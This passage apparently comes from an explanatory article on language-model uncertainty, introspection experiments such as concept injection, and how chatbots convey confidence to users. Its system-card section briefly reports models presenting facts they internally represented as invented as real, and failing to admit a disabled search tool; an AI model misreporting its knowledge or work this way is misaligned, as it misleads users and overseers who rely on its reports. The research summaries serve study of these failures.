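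The result doesn't apply to every wrong answer, because Zhao and colleagues selected cases where the correct answer had lowered confidence. In another group, the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were all different from those in the first group. The model could sometimes respond to the truth, but it used other parts of the network.

Changing the circuit also improved calibration. When the researchers replaced the activations of ten components in Llama with fixed averages, its ECE on a trivia set fell from 0.57 to 0.02 and its Brier score from 0.50 to 0.16. These scores don't show that Llama's confidence had become useful for finding mistakes, because a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Gentler steering gave a higher ECE of 0.06 but a slightly better Brier score of 0.15. Platt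 scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to stated confidence using graded answers, brought ECE below 0.01 without changing the network. Zhao and colleagues explain the overconfidence more than they offer a better way to correct it.

### Four places to observe uncertainty

Studies that measure uncertainty at different points in a network can reach different conclusions about the same answer. Liang and colleagues identify four such points in their November 2026 survey:

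- the updates that individual components add to the activations
- the activations themselves
- the probabilities of the next tokens
- the probabilities of different meanings, after grouping answers that say the same thing

Each stage is calculated from the one before, so information can be lost but not added. For example, if one component adds 3 to an activation and another subtracts 3, the sum is unchanged, and the conflict is visible only in the separate updates. Grouping answers by meaning also discards information, but this can help because it removes differences in wording that make a model look uncertain.

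Later components of a network receive only the sum of earlier updates, so a researcher who examines the updates separately could find a conflict that the rest of the network has no way to detect. If the model doesn't report that conflict, it would be misleading to say that it failed to report what it knows.

Liang and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty, which they define as the spread of a model's possible predictions, from confidence, which is its belief that an answer is correct. A model can have little uncertainty about a false answer. A probe for one is therefore a poor standard for judging a model's reports about the other.

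### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers usually don't know exactly what a model's internal state represents, so the model's reports about it are hard to check. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding a known state through concept injection, a form of steering. To make a direction for text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on such text and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one. When he added the capitals direction, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

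When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time, and other models did so less often. According to Singh and colleagues, the models raised very few false alarms when Lindsey injected nothing. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that said yes on 20% of all trials, regardless of whether a concept was injected, would have the same detection rate.

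Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and a model reports one on 20% of those trials and 1% of the others. Its reports of an injection would be good evidence, since they would be right 95% of the time. But a denial would only lower the chance that an injection took place from 50% to 45%.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. If an injection pushes a model towards the word "love", it might write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought makes this explanation less likely, because a push towards "love" doesn't push the model to answer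 "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested Claude's reports about its intentions by inserting the out-of-place word "bread" into its reply, as if Claude had written it. When asked, Claude said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. Its judgement depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text, and changing those activations could make it claim a word it hadn't chosen.

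A correct detection doesn't make the rest of a report reliable. Claude also described the injected thought as overly intense, and Lindsey warns that Claude may have invented such details.

### The case for stricter tests

Singh and colleagues argue that experiments like these don't show introspection in the strong sense. They compare second-order computation to a program that can obtain descriptions of its own values and act on them, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. It would detect many injections without representing anything about its own state.

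They first re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels calculated from its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had trained a probe on sentences about right and wrong actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and used its readings to divide the sentences into two groups. The model received some sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. It did well, but it might have relied on the ethics of each sentence instead of its activations.

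Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so the new groups still came from the model's activations but no longer matched an obvious feature of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group. For another set of labels, simple classifiers did as well as the model even though they used only its initial representations of the words, before the network had processed them in context.

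They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model predicted how strongly it held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B. The models themselves scored 46% and 48%.

These controls remove the evidence for privileged access in both tests, but they don't prove that the models lack it. An outsider's success shows only that the test didn't require private information. A model that can't report an arbitrary pattern in its activations might still report a meaningful one, just as a person can report hunger but not the firing of a random set of neurons.

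Concept injection meets the requirement of privileged access, because the activations change while the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues therefore tested what the models were detecting. They added trials that had no injection but included a strange instruction, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Lindsey's basic result had replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models often classified these prompts as injections too.

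That mistake is partly excusable when there are only two options, because the prompt has, in a sense, put an idea into the model's mind, and "no injection" may not seem right either. But when Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the prompt, the models still failed. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The reports seem to reflect that something is unusual, but not what caused it.

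The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models. They also accept that a system could represent its own states without being able to identify their source. A model that fails to identify the source could therefore still be performing second-order computation, though there is less evidence that it is.

### How a model locates an injection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test that makes it harder for a model to guess the answer from the text. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or made no change, and the model had to name the affected position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of its reply, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue.

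The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions, with the range in brackets. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Named the right position | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 11% (3–27%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 37% (3–87%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 12% (0–50%) |

Llama did worst when the positions were labelled with digits in a shuffled order. It reported a position in 87% of the trials without an injection, but located real injections 36% of the time. A model can therefore be poor at judging whether something was injected and still have some ability to tell where. These figures show the models at their best, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located most accurately in earlier trials.

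The researchers then traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model reported a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the gate heads carried activations from an injection at one position and the router heads carried activations from an injection at a second position, the model usually reported the second position. Restoring the gate heads to their normal state suppressed reports of any position, even when the router heads still carried information about the location.

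This answers part of the criticism. The prompt text didn't indicate where the injection was, and the models couldn't locate injections of random directions of the same size, so they weren't just responding to large activations. Injecting "bread" at the sixth position makes the model more likely to answer with that position's label rather than to write "bread", so the answer also isn't a direct translation of the injected concept.

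Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the state and doesn't simply translate it into words. This definition is reasonable but weaker than the one Singh and colleagues use. The gate and router heads form a route from a changed state to a report about it, but a rule that detects unusual activations and passes on their position would also need such a route. So finding the route doesn't show that the network represents that its state has changed.

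### One cause for the decision and the report

Atkinson and colleagues propose a different standard in their October 2026 study of models with planted decision rules. They count a self-report as introspection if it is both accurate and grounded, meaning it comes from the process it describes. A shared cause for the decision and the report would be evidence of grounding.

Their comparison of accurate and inaccurate models couldn't separate accuracy from length of training, but another of their experiments avoids this problem. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it learned to choose well but not to report its preferences. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Forcing the network to store the preferences in its early layers seems to have made them available to the parts that describe preferences in words.

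This weakens the stored-knowledge objection, because a separate fact about the preferences would have no obvious reason to depend on where the network stored the preferences themselves. It doesn't satisfy Singh and colleagues, however, because a single representation of "prefers quiet" could drive both the choice and the statement without the network representing that it has this preference. The shared-cause standard is still useful to someone relying on the report, because a report with the same source as the decision is less likely to go out of date.

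### Confidence in one answer and the line between categories

Detection rates from concept injection are weak evidence of how reliable confidence reports are. Lindsey and Zou et al. chose the layer and strength at which their models did best, and an injection is a strong, artificial change to a model's activations, unlike ordinary doubt about an answer. A model might detect an injection but be unable to distinguish 70% confidence from 80%. Another might miss every injection and still give useful confidence reports through the assessment it makes just after answering.

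Researchers can still test a report by changing an internal state and checking whether the report changes accordingly. Gemma's confidence reports passed this test when researchers swapped its activations. Reports of sampling temperature are less promising because the network never receives that setting. Even without second-order computation, a confidence report would be useful if it came directly from the model's assessment of its answer and that assessment tracked correctness. However, evidence from Kumaran and from Zhao and colleagues suggests that the assessment often tracks the model's commitment to the answer instead.

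Category boundaries are harder for a model to report than uncertainty. Doubt about an answer can be present in the activations while the model evaluates that answer, but a boundary depends on how the model would classify other cases, which it may not represent at the time. For example, a model that classes a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk need not have any internal record that its answer would change at 122. Without that record, even perfect access to its current state wouldn't reveal the threshold. The model would need to simulate its answers to other cases or, like the models with planted preferences, learn the rule in a form it can describe.

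Researchers could test whether a model can tell when a case is borderline. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes steering a model with increasing strength until its answer flips. An answer that flips under weaker steering is treated as more uncertain. Applied to classifications, this measure could identify cases close to the network's internal boundary between categories, and researchers could then check whether the model reports more doubt about them. Because the result would depend on the direction of steering, they would also need to check that small changes to the case itself flip the same classifications.

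## Released chatbots and the people who read their confidence

Few chatbot users ask for a confidence percentage. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. They most often checked answers by looking for more information online, and asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. Most users therefore judge certainty from how an answer sounds, whether it contains a hedge, and whether the chatbot answers at all.

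Those signals can mislead. The consumer organisation Which? reports that ChatGPT called travel insurance mandatory for visits to Schengen countries. The law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. Copilot told users they were always entitled to a full refund if a flight was cancelled or delayed, which is also wrong. Neither answer, as reported, allowed for exceptions.

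Refusals are ambiguous too. In *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) put 100 questions about that year's UK general election to three chatbots. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity generally answered, while Gemini often declined. A chatbot may decline an election question because its developer wants it to avoid the subject, so a user who takes the refusal to mean the facts are unclear may be mistaken.

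Trust in chatbots is also linked to how often people notice their mistakes. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, among people who use AI to look up facts, 21% of those who often came across false answers rated chatbots at six or higher on a ten-point trust scale, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never did. Finding errors may lower trust, but people who already trust chatbots may also check less and so find fewer errors.

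### Full Fact's daily questions

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff compared the answers by hand with their own benchmark answers and marked them for accuracy, timeliness, consistency, balance and transparency. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty.

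On many questions the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. Many of the mistakes concerned time and place. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. (To take an invented example, "you have to pay for NHS prescriptions" is true for many people in England and false in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.)

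Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Even rare failures matter, because an ordinary user asks once. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in ten, that user has a 10% chance of seeing only the wrong answer. Someone who asks every day for ten weeks will almost certainly see both answers and know that one of them is wrong.

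Daily variation differs somewhat from sample agreement, though, because a released chatbot may search the web and its developer may update it. Monday's answer can therefore differ from Sunday's even if the model was never unsure.

These answers often failed to warn the reader. In many cases, adding "in England" or "as of last April" would have been enough. Stating a confidence level would not have solved the problem, because the chatbot had left out a condition. "You have to pay for NHS prescriptions, and I'm 95% sure" doesn't help someone in Cardiff, where prescriptions are free. Full Fact groups communicating uncertainty with citing good sources and separating fact from opinion. Its summary of findings also doesn't distinguish wrong answers that carried a warning from those that didn't.

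In a larger test of public information, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the government's website. It used them to test 11 models, recording how often each was accurate and how often it declined to answer. The institute concluded that the models were competitive with one another but that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. A good average doesn't help someone who gets a bad answer, especially if it reads just like a good one.

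### What developers measure

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of factual knowledge across 41 topics, without web access. Each answer counts as right, wrong or an abstention. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so abstaining earns zero. Opus 5 scored 0.49.

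Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than the earlier Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher. If these figures are percentage points, Opus 5 attempted about 17 more questions in every hundred and got 11 more right and 6 more wrong. That raises the net score by 5 points. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, as in Kalai and colleagues' exam with a 75% threshold, the same change would lower the score by 7 points ($11 - 3 \times 6 = -7$). Whether the newer model handles its uncertainty better depends on how much a mistake harms the user.

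OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI counted how often the new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if Sol wrote some of the reported answers, the comparison was biased against it, because those conversations were chosen for containing its errors. The hallucination section also gives no figure for abstentions, so some of the improvement may come from Astra saying less rather than knowing more.

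Both companies have released newer models since, but these cards show what such tests measure. Unlike ConfidenceBench, none of the tests described above compares the model's stated numerical confidence with its results.

An error count ignores how confident a chatbot was in its wrong answers. Suppose two chatbots are asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, which was in 1932. One answers "1931, and I'm 95% sure". The other answers "Possibly 1931, but I'm only 40% sure". Each has made one error, but the Brier penalty is 0.90 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The second penalty is smaller because that chatbot stated lower confidence, which gave its user good reason to look the date up.

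The "Overconfidence" test in Anthropic's card measures whether Claude checks before it acts. A teammate gives Claude a faulty command for unfamiliar software and asks for something similar, and Claude should read the documentation before running a command that might change something. Opus 5 got a nearly perfect score, but the same card reports a surprising number of cases in which the model "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". A model can therefore be careful about checking commands and still sound too certain when it answers questions.

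Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. In some transcripts, these descriptions indicated that the model represented a fact as invented while presenting it to the user as real. The descriptions are generated text and may be wrong, but if they are right, these were failures of reporting rather than of knowledge. The evidence can't show how common such failures are, because Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and most came from an earlier version of the model.

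Some of the other tests come closer to checking self-reports. One Anthropic test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it stated elsewhere. This can catch a model that misstates its own view, but a model that sincerely holds a false belief will pass. OpenAI gives models a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool, and checks whether the model admits this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. Astra's lower rate is a useful improvement in honesty, but it is much easier for a model to notice a broken tool than a false memory.

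### How people respond to a confidence rating

Developers could add a confidence rating to every answer. Warren and colleagues tested how people would respond, first interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels such as "high". One said the rating would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself".

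Most respondents to the larger survey also wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure. Of the 1,000 people surveyed, 79% thought this was important for health questions, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and trips. About 81% had noticed a false or inaccurate answer in the previous month.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose five times too high.

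Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed source icons alone, or one of four confidence indicators:

- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons with a confident or cautious sentence in the answer

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

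High confidence raised the average accuracy rating slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a random person who saw high confidence would give a higher rating than a random person who saw low confidence about 55% of the time. Whether the answer was right made almost the same difference, with averages of 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. People were poor at spotting mistakes, so even a weak cue could affect their ratings as much as correctness did.

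The type of indicator also affected people's trust before they learned the truth. Small confidence labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the differences were again small, and many indicators produced no more trust than having no indicator. More trust isn't necessarily better, since an indicator should also make people doubt wrong answers.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. We should expect this, because an indicator of confidence is no longer useful once you know whether the answer is right. Outside an experiment, though, users aren't told after each answer whether it was right, so their first impression may be all they have when deciding whether to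 take a pill.

Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell by 0.57 points after a high confidence rating and by 0.41 after a low one. They suggest that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly. That is plausible, but high ratings had also improved people's first impressions, so part of the larger fall may have cancelled that earlier gain.

The experiment can't show how much a good confidence rating would help. The researchers attached high and low ratings to right and wrong answers alike, so the ratings didn't indicate which answers to trust. Each person also saw only one answer and had nothing to lose by misjudging it. Someone who used a well-calibrated chatbot for months might learn to rely on its ratings or stop noticing them.

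### One number, several meanings

Interviewees disagreed about what a confidence rating meant, and several changed their interpretation during a single interview. Better calibration can't fix this problem. The table shows four interpretations they gave, with a likely consequence of each for someone who sees "85% confident".

| What the reader thinks it means | What the reader may do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be costly |
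| 85% of the answer is accurate | Trust the main point and expect a minor slip |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Judge the source instead of the answer |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Skip checking |

If the chatbot is perfectly calibrated, 15 of every 100 answers it marks 85% are wrong. A reader with the first interpretation expects those 15 errors, while a reader with the last one may accept all of them. A reader with the second interpretation who asks about labetalol may assume that the dose is right and only some detail is off, when the dose itself is wrong.

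Neither the Brier score nor expected calibration error measures this, because neither formula includes the reader's interpretation. A chatbot could therefore have an excellent score and still leave many users overconfident.

Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a rating means and where it comes from. A sentence such as "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" would rule out most of the misreadings, though their experiment didn't test such a sentence. An interview participant proposed highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer, which would show whether the doubt concerned the dose or something less important. But Warren and colleagues report that in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting made people less likely to rely too heavily on a model and also more likely to reject correct answers.
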